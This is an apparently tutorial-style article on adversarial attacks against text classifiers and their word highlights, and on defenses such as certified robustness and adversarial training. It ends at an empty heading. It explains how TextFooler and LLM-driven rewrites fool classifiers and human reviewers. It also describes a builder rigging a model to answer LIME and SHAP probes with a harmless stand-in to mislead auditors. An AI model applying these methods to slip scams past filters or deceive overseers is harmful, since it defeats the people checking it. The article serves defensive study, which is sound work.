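# Defending text classifiers and their explanations against deliberate manipulation

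## How changed wording can mislead a classifier and its highlights

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document to one of a fixed set of categories. Email providers use classifiers to catch spam, social networks to find abusive comments, and companies to sort customer requests. Many of these systems pass risky cases to a person, and some also highlight the words that contributed most to the decision so that the person can check it quickly. For example, a flat-rental website might scan users' messages, flag likely scams, and show each flagged message to a reviewer with a few words highlighted.

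Some people choose the words in their messages to get past the filter. An adversarial example is a text that someone has altered to mislead a model, and an attack is the method of altering it. A common attack on text replaces a few words with near-synonyms, so that a human reader understands the message the same way but the classifier may label it differently. The same kind of edit can also change which words are highlighted. Some defenses train the classifier on altered texts. Others prove, for one text at a time, that no alteration of a stated kind can change the label.

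### From words to a label

Neural networks work on numbers, so the text has to become numbers first. A tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its number in a fixed vocabulary. The system then looks up each number in a table and retrieves an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that the model learned in training. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that many classifiers still build on, uses 768 numbers per token in its standard version. The network passes these vectors through a series of layers and produces one score for each category. If *E* is the step from a text *s* to its vectors and *f* the step from vectors to scores, the label is the category *l* with the highest score:

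$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{l} f(E(s))_l$$

Most systems rescale the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, such as 0.93 for "scam" and 0.07 for "ordinary".

A large language model can also classify text by answering a question. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) instructed two small language models to answer 0 for a negative review and 1 for a positive one, and took the digit as the label. Developers can use such a model as is (zero-shot) or fine-tune it by continuing its training on labeled examples. Small fine-tuned classifiers remain attractive because they are fast and cheap to run and lose little accuracy. *Q-FAKER* (2025) reports 98.4% accuracy for a fine-tuned BERT on a spam dataset, compared with 95.6% and 98.1% for two zero-shot language models with about sixty times as many parameters.

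A classifier can give different labels to two texts with the same meaning. When a writer swaps "deposit" for "retainer", the network receives a different vector. It learned which combinations of vectors go with which label from a finite set of examples, and it may give the new combination a different label.

### Scoring the words

An attribution is a score for how much a word contributed to the prediction. The highlights are the highest-scoring words. There are several ways to compute the scores, and they can give different results for the same message.

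Gradient-based attribution looks inside the network. A gradient measures how fast the score for a label would change if one number in a word's vector changed slightly. The simplest version, the saliency map, adds up the sizes of these rates over all the numbers in the word's vector. For word *i*, with $X_{ji}$ as the *j*-th number in its vector, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, write it as

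$$A_i = \sum_{j} \left| \frac{\partial f(X)_l}{\partial X_{ji}} \right|$$

Saliency can underrate an important word when the network's score is already close to its maximum, because small changes to the input then hardly move the score and the word's gradient is small. The integrated gradients method therefore averages the gradients along a straight line from an input in which every vector is zero to the real text. It then multiplies each average by the corresponding number in the word's vector and adds up the products for each word.

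LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of the message with random words removed and records the model's score for each. It then fits a simple formula in which each word present adds a fixed amount to the score, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. These fitted amounts are the attributions. If the "scam" score tends to drop sharply in copies without "deposit", that word gets a high attribution. The formula leaves out interactions between words, and because the copies are random, two runs on the same message can produce different highlights.

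Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the words are the players. Words are added one by one to an empty message, and each changes the score when it is added. A word's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For example, a model might give a "scam" score of 0.1 to an empty message, 0.3 to "deposit" alone, 0.2 to "today" alone and 0.9 to both. "Deposit" adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.7 if it comes second, so its value is 0.45. The value of "today" is 0.35. The two values add up to 0.8, which is the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Twenty words have more than two quintillion possible orders, so the usual software, SHAP, estimates the average.

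An attacker can also use these scores to find where an edit will have the most effect. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) used SHAP to choose which words to alter in Arabic tweets. Changing conjunctions alone cut the accuracy of BERT-type sentiment classifiers by up to 58%.

### TextFooler, a word-substitution attack

TextFooler, the attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, is still a standard test. It assumes the attacker can submit texts to the classifier and see the label and its score, but knows nothing about the model's internals.

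The attack first ranks the words. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the score of the correct label falls:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \text{ without } w)$$

where *F* is the classifier's score and *Y* the correct label. If the deletion is enough to change the label, the attack also adds the rise in the new label's score. It then drops words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them would wreck the grammar.

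Next, the attack collects up to 50 possible replacements for the most influential word, choosing words with nearby vectors in embeddings built to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart. It keeps the candidates with the same part of speech, tries each one in the sentence, and uses a separate language model to discard those that change the sentence's meaning too much. If any remaining candidates change the label, the attack picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that most lowers the correct label's score and moves on to the next word.

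Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler on 1,000 test texts from each of several collections. On IMDB film reviews, which average 215 words, it cut a fine-tuned BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. The attack changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length, and needed 1,134 queries per review on average. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, later repeated the attack on a BERT model for the same kind of review. Of all the test reviews, the model classified 91% correctly when they were unaltered (its clean accuracy) and 20.1% correctly after TextFooler had searched for a harmful change (its accuracy under attack). The attack therefore made the model misclassify about 78% of the reviews it had originally classified correctly.

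### Substitutions against current language models

TextFooler made BERT's accuracy collapse, but BERT is now an old model. Newer and larger models resist simple word substitutions better, though how much better depends on who searches for the substitutions and how hard they search.

*Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) describes an attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Meta. The attack asks the model how confident it is and uses the stated confidence in place of the hidden score. On single sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 collection), replacing at most five words lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 72.7%, so about a fifth of the correct answers flipped. One of the sentences called a film "a refreshingly serious look at young women". The model labeled it positive until the attack changed it to "a blithely serious heed at young women". A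 person would probably still guess that the writer liked the film, but "blithely" does not mean "refreshingly", and "heed at" is ungrammatical. Some successes in this literature are of this quality, and they are better evidence of how a model handles garbled text than of how it handles synonyms.

An attack's success also depends on how many queries it can make. Liang and colleagues allowed their attack 100 queries per text, with only the label as feedback. It succeeded against a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on 32.1% of short film reviews and 3.9% of Yelp reviews, which are about seven times as long. The model's clean accuracy was at least 97% on both. A hundred queries are probably too few for a long text, since TextFooler, with more than a thousand, remained effective on long reviews.

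Edits prepared against one model are also not a reliable test of another model's robustness. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), TextFooler changed the prediction of a classifier based on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, on 15.6% of 1,416 test items. The same altered texts lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o by only 2.6%. But TextFooler had tuned those texts to ModernBERT, and a search aimed at GPT-4o might have found more edits that fooled it.

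The most recent measurements concern Jev, a language model from the company TypeSafe that web services use as a classifier. It returns a choice with a probability instead of written text. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked it with eight methods, TextFooler among them, alongside misspellings and rewritten sentences. On a sample of 50 SST-2 sentences, at least one method changed the decision for 93.9% of those Jev had classified correctly. The rate fell to 73.5% when they counted only altered sentences that two other language models, without seeing the reference answer, both labeled in agreement with it. For text messages that Jev sorted into spam and ordinary messages, the rate was 81.2% before this check and 64.6% after it. Most of the apparent failures therefore remained after the check, but a good part of them came from edits that had arguably changed the right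 answer.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same version of Jev in *JevAdvBench* and got a much lower number for substitutions. Their 862 questions cover tasks such as customer support and moderation, and they too counted only decisions that were correct before the attack and edits that didn't change the right answer. Synonym swaps and paraphrases each flipped at most 9.1% of decisions. Resending an identical request flipped 0.17%, the level of chance variation. Inserting a flawed argument for the wrong answer into the text flipped 77.2%.

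These two results differ less than the figures 73.5% and 9.1% make it seem. Lan and colleagues counted a text as broken if any of eight methods worked, while Hu and colleagues scored each method separately. The label of a one-sentence film review may also depend on one or two words, unlike that of a support ticket. The pooled figure also doesn't show how much of the damage TextFooler did. Still, the second result is more useful to someone building a message filter on a current model. Synonyms alone seem much less dangerous to such a model than they were to BERT, but attackers who can add sentences seem to be a large danger. Attackers can also use one language model to rewrite a text so that it fools another. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) found this far more effective than unguided edits.

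### Wrong labels and wrong highlights

Editing a few words can do other harm besides changing the label. The table shows an invented message to a prospective tenant on the rental website, with edits that mislead the system in different ways.

| Message | Label | Highlights | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the deposit today or lose the flat. | Scam | send, deposit | None |
| Send the **retainer** today or lose the flat. | Ordinary | retainer, flat | The label changes |
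| Send the deposit today or **forfeit** the flat. | Scam | or, flat | The highlights change |
| **Forward** the deposit today or lose the flat. | Ordinary | today, flat | The label changes and the highlights look normal |

When the scam message uses the word "retainer", the classifier doesn't flag it. But a supervisor who checks a sample of unflagged messages would find that unusual word highlighted and could work out what went wrong.

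The edit to "forfeit" is a prediction-preserving attack, which changes the highlights but not the label. The classifier still flags the message, but the reviewer sees "or" and "flat" marked as the evidence, concludes that the system has made an obvious mistake, and lets the message through. Ivankay and colleagues built such an attack by adapting TextFooler's procedure to look for the replacement that changes the words' attribution scores most without changing the label. In one of their examples, a news item kept its label "World", with its probability falling only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the old and new scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.07). One of the edits replaced "rumsfeld" with "clinton", which readers would not accept as a synonym.

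The last row is an explanation-preserving attack, which changes the label while keeping the responsible words out of the highlights. "Forward" caused the error, but the supervisor sees only "today" and "flat" highlighted, which fit an ordinary message about a viewing. The explanation makes things worse because it makes a wrong decision look as if it has been checked.

In all of these cases the attacker controls only the text. A dishonest builder can also choose the training data, the model and the explanation software to hide what the model relies on. LIME and SHAP query the model with copies of a text that have words missing. A builder can train the system to recognize these copies and answer them with a second, harmless model, so that an auditor sees acceptable highlights while a different model classifies real messages. Defenses against altered wording are designed for honest builders,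 so an auditor who doubts the builder needs other means, such as access to the model itself and the data behind it.

### Measuring and proving

Accuracy under attack depends on the search used, so if TextFooler fails on a message, a harmful rewording that it never tried may still exist. If only 20 words in a film review have five acceptable substitutes each, the review has about 3.7 quadrillion possible wordings, and TextFooler tested roughly a thousand per review. It also fixes one replacement before testing the next, so it can miss combinations that work only together. A better search finds more harmful changes. On a sample of question and method pairs, Hu and colleagues flipped 13.1% of Jev's decisions with a single proposed edit, and 43.2% of the same model's decisions when the search could learn from earlier attempts. Measured accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the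 classifier's accuracy against the worst allowed change.

A proof covers the changes that nobody tried. It begins with a perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of a text that the attacker is assumed to be able to produce. With $S(x)$ as that set for a text *x* with correct label *y*, *S-GBT* (2026) states the goal as

$$f(x') = f(x) = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x)$$

A certificate is a proof that no member of the set changes the prediction for that text. Some methods provide one with certainty and others at a stated confidence, such as 99%. Ye and colleagues point out that most defenses against synonym substitution come without a certificate, so a stronger attacker may eventually break them. An exact certificate rules out every attack within the set but does not cover texts outside it. If the list of substitutes for "deposit" includes "payment" but not "retainer", a scammer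 who writes "retainer" may still get the message through, even though the proof is valid.

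## Defining what the attacker is allowed to change

The perturbation set contains every text an attacker is allowed to produce by editing the original. Someone building a message filter, for example, has to decide whether the attacker may replace "deposit" with "retainer", and every later robustness figure depends on such decisions. The set must be precise enough for a program to check whether a text belongs to it. It should cover the edits that real attackers make but exclude any that change the correct label, since a classifier should respond to those.

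### Lists of substitutes

The simplest sets let one word replace another and leave the length of the text alone. If $S_i(x)$ is the list of words allowed at position *i* of a text *x*, including the original word, the perturbation set is

$$S(x) = \{x' : x'_i \in S_i(x) \text{ for every position } i\}$$

If position *i* has $s_i$ substitutes, the number of versions of the text, counting the original, is the product of $(1 + s_i)$ over all positions. For example, if "Send the deposit today or lose the flat" has two substitutes each for "send", "deposit" and "flat" and one each for "today" and "lose", it has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 versions. If the attacker may change at most two words, that number falls to 34.

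Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, built such lists automatically for film reviews. Ordinary word vectors put words that occur in similar contexts close together, and *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) points out that this includes antonyms. Jia and colleagues therefore measured word similarity with counter-fitted vectors, which correct for this and which TextFooler also uses. For each word, they took at most eight nearest neighbors and dropped any beyond a fixed distance.

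A language model then removes substitutes that don't fit the sentence. With *P* as the probability that it gives to a passage made up of the word and the six words on either side, a substitute stays on the list if

$$\log P(\text{passage with substitute}) \ge \log P(\text{original passage}) - 5$$

In natural logarithms, this means a substitute may make the passage up to about 148 times less probable, which is lenient. In the altered reviews that Jia and colleagues print, "beautiful movie" becomes "handsome movie" and "creepy guy" becomes "terrifying buddy".

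The lists are based on those in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which presents an attack known as the genetic attack because it evolves a population of altered texts. That attack looked up the neighbors of the current wording after every edit, so it could replace the same word several times and drift away from the original meaning. Jia and colleagues instead compute every list from the original text and allow one replacement per position, so the order of the edits no longer affects whether a text belongs to the set.

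This threat model doesn't limit the number of substitutions, so the attacker may change every word at once. The median IMDB review has 10<sup>31</sup> possible versions, and the largest number for any review is 10<sup>271</sup>. Thirty-three words with eight substitutes each are enough to reach 10<sup>31</sup>. A computer that classified a billion versions per second would need about 300 trillion years to check that many.

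In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) limited the number of substitutions per text to keep the set of altered versions small. They took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and kept those with the same part of speech as the original word. For typos, they allowed one alternative per character, taken from a neighboring key on an American keyboard. The table gives the largest number of altered versions for any test sentence from the SST film reviews.

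| Changes allowed | Versions with synonyms | Versions with typos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 206 |
| 2 | 674 | 21,116 |
| 3 | 5,136 | 1,436,026 |

The typo figures are simple to reproduce. In the largest case 205 characters can change, each in one way, so the number of versions with up to three typos is

$$1 + 205 + \binom{205}{2} + \binom{205}{3} = 1{,}436{,}026$$

A computer can classify all of these versions, and Huang and colleagues did so to find harmful changes that an ordinary attack had missed. But the set leaves out most of the ways people alter spelling, such as when a scammer doubles a letter ("depposit") or drops one.

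### Treating all synonyms as one word

If the system replaced every word with a code for its group of synonyms before classifying, swapping synonyms would change nothing, and the classifier would seem to need no further defense.

Giving similar words the same code fails because similarity does not carry over from one pair of words to the next. In an invented example, "good" is close to "decent", "decent" to "passable", "passable" to "mediocre" and "mediocre" to "bad". If neighbors must share a code, all five words get the same one. When Jia and colleagues followed these links through their vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 of them ended up in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A classifier that saw only the codes could not distinguish praise from criticism. Giving each word its own list of substitutes avoids the problem, because "decent" can be on the list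 for "good" without "bad" being on it too.

Of the remaining 30,878 words, 24,389 have no neighbors, so the attacker can never change them. Words outside the vocabulary have no substitutes either. Jia and colleagues deleted those outside words from the reviews because training a model for certificates strongly favors basing its decisions on them. They kept the vocabulary words without neighbors, so a model could still rely on those, even though a real scammer can change them like any other word.

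### Inserted words, deleted words and rewritten messages

Attackers don't have to keep the length of a message fixed. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, use it to define a perturbation set with a budget of *r* edits:

$$B_r(x) = \{x' : \text{dist}(x', x) \le r\}$$

The builder still has to choose which of the three operations to count and what unit a single edit changes. If the unit is a word between spaces, replacing "deposit" with "depposit" counts as one edit, as does replacing it with any other string that has no spaces. Splitting it into "de posit" counts as two edits, a substitution and an insertion. If the unit is a character, the misspelling and the split each count as one edit.

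Edit distance covers attacks that a list of substitutes misses. *CERT-ED* points out that a single inserted word voids a certificate that covers only substitutions. But edit distance also lets the attacker put any word anywhere. Huang, Marchant and colleagues assume a vocabulary of 50,265 words when they count versions. With that vocabulary, the eight-word message about the flat has about 854,000 versions within one edit. One of them is "Send the form today or lose the flat", which could be an honest reminder from a letting agent.

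The direction of the edits can matter too. A working filter receives only the final message, not the scammer's original draft, so the defender needs to consider which drafts could have led to that message. Direction makes no difference when all three operations are allowed, because one edit can always undo another. But nearest-neighbor lists are not always symmetric. "Deposit" might be among the eight nearest neighbors of "retainer" while eight other words are closer to "deposit" than "retainer" is. A certificate for a message containing "deposit" would then not cover a draft that said "retainer".

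Another option is to measure distance between word vectors. *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation* (La Malfa, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examines how far the vectors of chosen words can move before the label changes. This approach suits the mathematics of neural networks, but the region around a text also contains wordings that make no sense, and a radius is hard to translate into a list of edits.

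Free rewriting is the hardest change to define, because nobody can list every way of saying something. It is also the change that current language models make easiest. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a classifier that sorts personal stories into true and invented, using only stories that the classifier had labeled correctly with at least 80% confidence. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 had up to ten attempts at each story and saw the classifier's label and confidence after each attempt. It made 90.6% of the invented stories pass as true, while human participants managed 52.7%. Only 4.2% of the true stories it rewrote passed as invented, but a scammer needs false statements to pass as true, which is where the model did well.

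Pfründer and colleagues also had other people rate how well each text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. The language model's versions scored as high as the originals, so they kept the gist. Some facts may still have changed, because a summary leaves out most details.

### What the attacker knows and how often they can try

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) can assume an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the model, the certification method and even its source of random numbers, because a certificate does not depend on how the attacker searches.

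Measured accuracy under attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit texts and see either a score or just the label. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares the text on a different model, then sends the finished text to the target model. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack to defeat it.

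Limiting queries makes some attacks harder but does not stop them all, since *Q-FAKER* generates its texts without querying the target. A tight limit may also force clumsier edits. *LBA* (2026) presents an attack for someone who sees only labels and can make very few queries. Its text was more fluent than that of the four rival methods, but GPT-4o judged only 38% of its altered film-review sentences fluent.

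Extra queries don't always make an attack much more successful. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) compared the search methods of TextFooler and the genetic attack on short film reviews, using the same rules for acceptable edits. TextFooler's search used an average of 77 queries per text and fooled BERT on 91.1% of the texts it attacked. The genetic search used 3,226 queries per text and reached 95.0%.

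Limits on the test can distort a result. In the *CERT-ED* experiments, an attack that ran for more than ten minutes counted as a failure. On one collection of long news articles, every run of an attack called CLARE against the defended model timed out. The model's accuracy under that attack was 93.2%, the same as its clean accuracy on the same sample of articles. This figure is almost no evidence of how well the defense works, because it reflects the time limit.

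### Human judgments of altered texts

Automatic attacks usually assume that a text keeps its label if a program scores it as similar to the original, but people often disagree. Morris and colleagues asked raters whether an edit had preserved the meaning of a passage, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Judges shown a mix of original sentences and ones altered by TextFooler correctly identified which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

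*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports a much larger study, with 378 participants and nine word-level attacks on reviews of at most 50 words. Participants gave the reference label to 88.78% of the original texts but only 71.86% of the altered ones. They suspected computer involvement in 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals.

The results behind these averages varied widely by attack. For BAE and CLARE, two attacks that let a language model propose the replacements, participants agreed with the reference label only 55.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 85.9% for TextFooler and 84.2% for Jia and colleagues' faster version of the genetic attack, and neither figure differed significantly from agreement on the original texts. This is fairly encouraging for Jia and colleagues' lists, although the attack could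 change at most 20% of the words in this study. Their perturbation set allows all the words to change at once, and texts altered that heavily probably keep their original label less often.

A word's nearest neighbors in a set of word vectors are often not its synonyms. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked at the 30 nearest neighbors of words in news items, using counter-fitted vectors. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense according to WordNet, a large dictionary database, and 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense. "Urge" is a synonym of "recommend", for example, but not in "I highly recommend it". WordNet omits many loose substitutes that would do in a casual message, and the eight nearest neighbors are likely to be better than the nearest 30. Even so, a builder who takes a list straight from word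 vectors should expect to delete a lot of it.

Attacks damage a text's meaning most where one detail decides the label. In the 2024 CheckThat! contest, teams tried to fool classifiers that detect misinformation. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that annotators judged only 7% of one team's altered fact-checking texts to have kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed meaning and 30% made no sense. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that 11% of another team's texts kept their meaning, far below what the automatic similarity scores had suggested.

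However, in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), people with experience of academic writing found synonym substitutions in research papers hard to spot, even when they knew someone might have altered the text. Edits may be easier to hide in a long technical paper than in a 50-word review. The language model's rewritten stories also kept their gist, so clumsy wording is more a weakness of the older word-swapping attacks than of attacks in general.

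### Sets that are too small or too large

The same classifier can look fragile or sturdy depending on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. Morris and colleagues tightened the rules of the TextFooler attack until raters agreed, on average, that its edits kept the meaning. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, out of a maximum of 1. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between the original and edited sentences, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

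BERT had no defense in either test. A company could add a worthless defense, test it only under the strict rules and report that most attacks fail. The strict rules are a fair test of whether BERT understands near-synonyms, but they are a poor model of a scammer, whose messages don't have to pass a grammar checker. Morris and colleagues make a related point about people who share illegal copies of documents. People who read those copies know that someone has altered the file and don't care, as long as they can read it. Similarly, a rental scam has to be understandable and persuasive, but it can contain mistakes.

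A perturbation set that is too large includes edits that change the correct label. *RS-Del* gives the example of "He likes cat", which is one substitution away from "He hates cat". If a sentiment classifier labels the first sentence positive and has a certificate for any one-word change, it must wrongly label the second sentence positive too. Better training cannot fix this, because the certificate requires both sentences to have the same label and the correct labels differ. A classifier that labels every message a scam is useless, even though it has a certificate for every text and every perturbation set.

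The largest reasonable edit budget depends on the text. La Malfa and colleagues proved for some film reviews that replacing a single word with any other word would not change the label. Long reviews often repeat their verdict. A short message may depend on one word, so two arbitrary edits, which is a reasonable budget for a page of text, can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

### A specification for the message filter

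The most important error for the rental website to prevent is classifying a scam as an ordinary message. Scammers gain little from having honest messages flagged, so the site can focus its certificates on scams. It also has to protect the highlights its reviewers rely on.

The table shows how the site might fill in a specification. The numbers are illustrative, and the site should adjust them after people have read a sample of altered messages. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) likewise calls for an annotation study to determine how much change is acceptable for each task.

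| Item | Choice for the rental website |
|---|---|
| Starting text | A scam message in English, up to 200 words long |
| Harm | The label changes to "ordinary", the highlights change under the same label, or the label changes and the highlights omit the responsible words |
| Substitutes | Up to eight per word, from counter-fitted neighbors and past scams; reviewers delete any that change the correct label; if "retainer" can replace "deposit", "deposit" can replace "retainer" |
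| Budget for substitutes | No limit |
| Other word edits | Up to two insertions, deletions or arbitrary replacements, only in messages of at least 50 words; a misspelled word counts as one replacement |
| Paraphrase | Any rewriting that still asks for money before a viewing; the site tests these but has no certificate for them |
| Attacker's knowledge | The model, the lists and the defense; the live site reveals only whether a message got through |
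| Queries | Unlimited for certificates; in tests, 10,000 per message on a copy of the model, and a separate run with 20 queries that return only the label |
| Human check | Three people label 200 altered messages mixed with 200 originals; the site shortens the lists if the altered scams lose their "scam" label clearly more often |
| Not covered | Images, links, other languages, and scams spread over several messages |

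## Training on adversarial examples

The most direct way to protect a classifier from altered texts is to train it on altered texts. A developer takes a scam message from the training data, looks for a version in the perturbation set that the current model gets wrong, and trains the model to label that version a scam too. This usually makes the classifier harder to fool, but it gives no certificate. How well it works depends mostly on how well the search finds harmful versions.

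### The min-max objective

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce a loss *L*, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training reduces the loss on the worst allowed version of each text instead:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(\theta, x', y) \right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training texts. The inner maximum is over the versions of a text the attacker can choose, and the outer minimum is over the model parameters the developer can choose. Suppose a scam message has three allowed versions, counting the original, and the model gives them "scam" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, their losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.61. If the original is the version with 0.9, ordinary training uses the loss of 0.11 and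 changes the parameters little. Adversarial training uses the loss of 1.61 and changes the parameters to raise the third version's "scam" probability. A different version may then have the highest loss, so the search has to be repeated.

Most developers keep the original texts in the training data so that the classifier stays accurate on unaltered text. For example, *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) adds the loss on the original text to the loss on the altered one.

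A long message has too many versions to try each one, so all practical methods approximate the inner maximum. The version a search finds has a loss at most equal to the true maximum. If the search is weak, the training loss looks low while harmful versions remain, and training cannot correct mistakes the search never finds.

### Small shifts in the word vectors

The cheapest searches leave the words alone and move their vectors. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, computed the gradient *g* of the correct label's log probability with respect to all the vectors in a text. They then took one step of length $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers this probability fastest:

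$$r = -\epsilon \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}$$

The model trains on both the original and shifted vectors. Miyato and colleagues also rescaled the vectors, because otherwise the model could make a shift of fixed length negligible by learning very large vectors.

A random step of the same length changes the log probability much less than the adversarial step does. The model represents an average IMDB review with about 61,000 numbers (239 words with 256 numbers each), and in that many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. If the log probability changes roughly linearly over such a short distance, a random step moves it only about 0.3% as far on average, and in the wrong direction half the time.

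Miyato and colleagues wanted to stop the model from fitting its training data too closely. They state that their method is not meant as a defense, since the shifted vectors match no word and an attacker who types messages cannot produce them. A variant called virtual adversarial training lowered the test error on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%. It compares the model's predictions before and after the shift, so it can also use unlabeled reviews.

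Two later methods apply the idea to large pre-trained models. The first, FreeLB (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), takes several small steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and pulling the shift back if it grows longer than $\epsilon$. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so three steps take roughly three times as long as ordinary training. The backward pass also yields the gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB averages these gradients over all the steps and updates the parameters once. The method raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of language tests, from 78.3 to 79.4.

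ALUM takes a single step and uses the label-free comparison. With *f(x)* as the model's prediction and $\delta$ as the shift, it minimizes

$$L(f(x), y) + \alpha \max_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta), f(x))$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much stability matters relative to accuracy. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, used it while pre-training BERT, when the model learns from unlabeled text, as well as in fine-tuning. A step takes about 1.5 times as long as usual, so they switched it on only for the second half of pre-training. The resulting model scored 90.8 on a question-answering test, compared with 89.6 for a BERT that had spent about the same time on ordinary training.

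None of these gains shows that the model resists word substitutions. An attacker who can shift word vectors can match one who edits text only if the allowed shift is long enough to reach the substitutes' vectors. Zhu and colleagues call the first attacker strictly stronger because it can also reach points that correspond to no word, but that is true only under this condition. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, limited the shift to a length of 0.003, which is almost certainly far less than the distance between any two words in BERT. Their BERT became slightly more accurate on unaltered reviews but easier to fool with TextFooler.

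### Searching over real words

Searching over real words produces training texts that an attacker could send, but the search is slow. TextFooler classifies a text once for every word to rank the words. Yoo and Qi's A2T ("attacking to training") ranks them all with one forward and one backward pass, using the size of the loss gradient for each word's vector. It then replaces words in that order with neighbors from counter-fitted vectors and uses a small language model to reject edits that change the sentence's meaning too much. A2T attacked 1,000 IMDB reviews in 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 seconds for TextFooler.

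A2T also saves time by attacking only part of the data. The model trains normally for one pass through the training set. Before each of the next three passes, A2T generates new adversarial examples equal in number to 20% of the set. Attacking a larger share did not make the model more robust.

In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) compared two schedules for generating adversarial examples. In offline augmentation, the developer trains a model, attacks it once, and trains a new model on the original and altered texts together. The altered texts target the first model's weaknesses, and the second model may have others. In online augmentation, the developer attacks the current model at every training step, and the resulting altered texts make up half of each batch. Online augmentation made the models much more robust but was much slower.

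Ivgi and Berant also improved the search. A greedy search like TextFooler's keeps the best replacement at each step and can get stuck. In one of their examples, the best first replacement lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.60, but no further replacements lead to a wrong label. Another lowers it only to 0.65, but later replacements can then produce a wrong label. Their best-first search keeps a ranked list of every partly altered text it has scored and can return to an earlier one. It also chooses which word to replace before choosing the replacement. With 100 replaceable words and eight synonyms each, this takes about 108 classifications per step instead of 800.

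Altinisik and colleagues measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of adversarial training. They trained BERT on IMDB reviews with several methods and attacked each model with TextFooler and three other word-substitution attacks. A lower attack success rate means a stronger defense.

| Training method | Training time (minutes) | Clean accuracy | TextFooler success rate | Average success rate of four attacks |
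|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79 | 93.5% | 80.6% | 63.8% |
| Shifted vectors | 158 | 93.8% | 94.7% | 66.2% |
| A2T | 1,601 | 92.6% | 86.5% | 59.5% |
| A2T with substitutes from a language model | 1,494 | 92.7% | 65.3% | 49.2% |
| Back-translation | 211 | 93.4% | 45.9% | 41.6% |

Back-translation did best here, although it involves no attack. It translates each review into another language and back, then adds the result to the training data. On short film reviews it had no lead. The four attacks succeeded there 56.5% of the time on average against classifiers trained with back-translation, 56.1% with A2T and 62.0% with ordinary training.

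The A2T row also differs from the method's original results. Yoo and Qi found that A2T training lowered TextFooler's success rate against BERT on IMDB from 85.0% to 66.0%, while Altinisik and colleagues found that it rose from 80.6% to 86.5%. Differences in training details and attack settings probably explain much of the discrepancy. A developer can't assume that a published ranking of these methods will carry over to a new dataset.

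### The region between a word's substitutes

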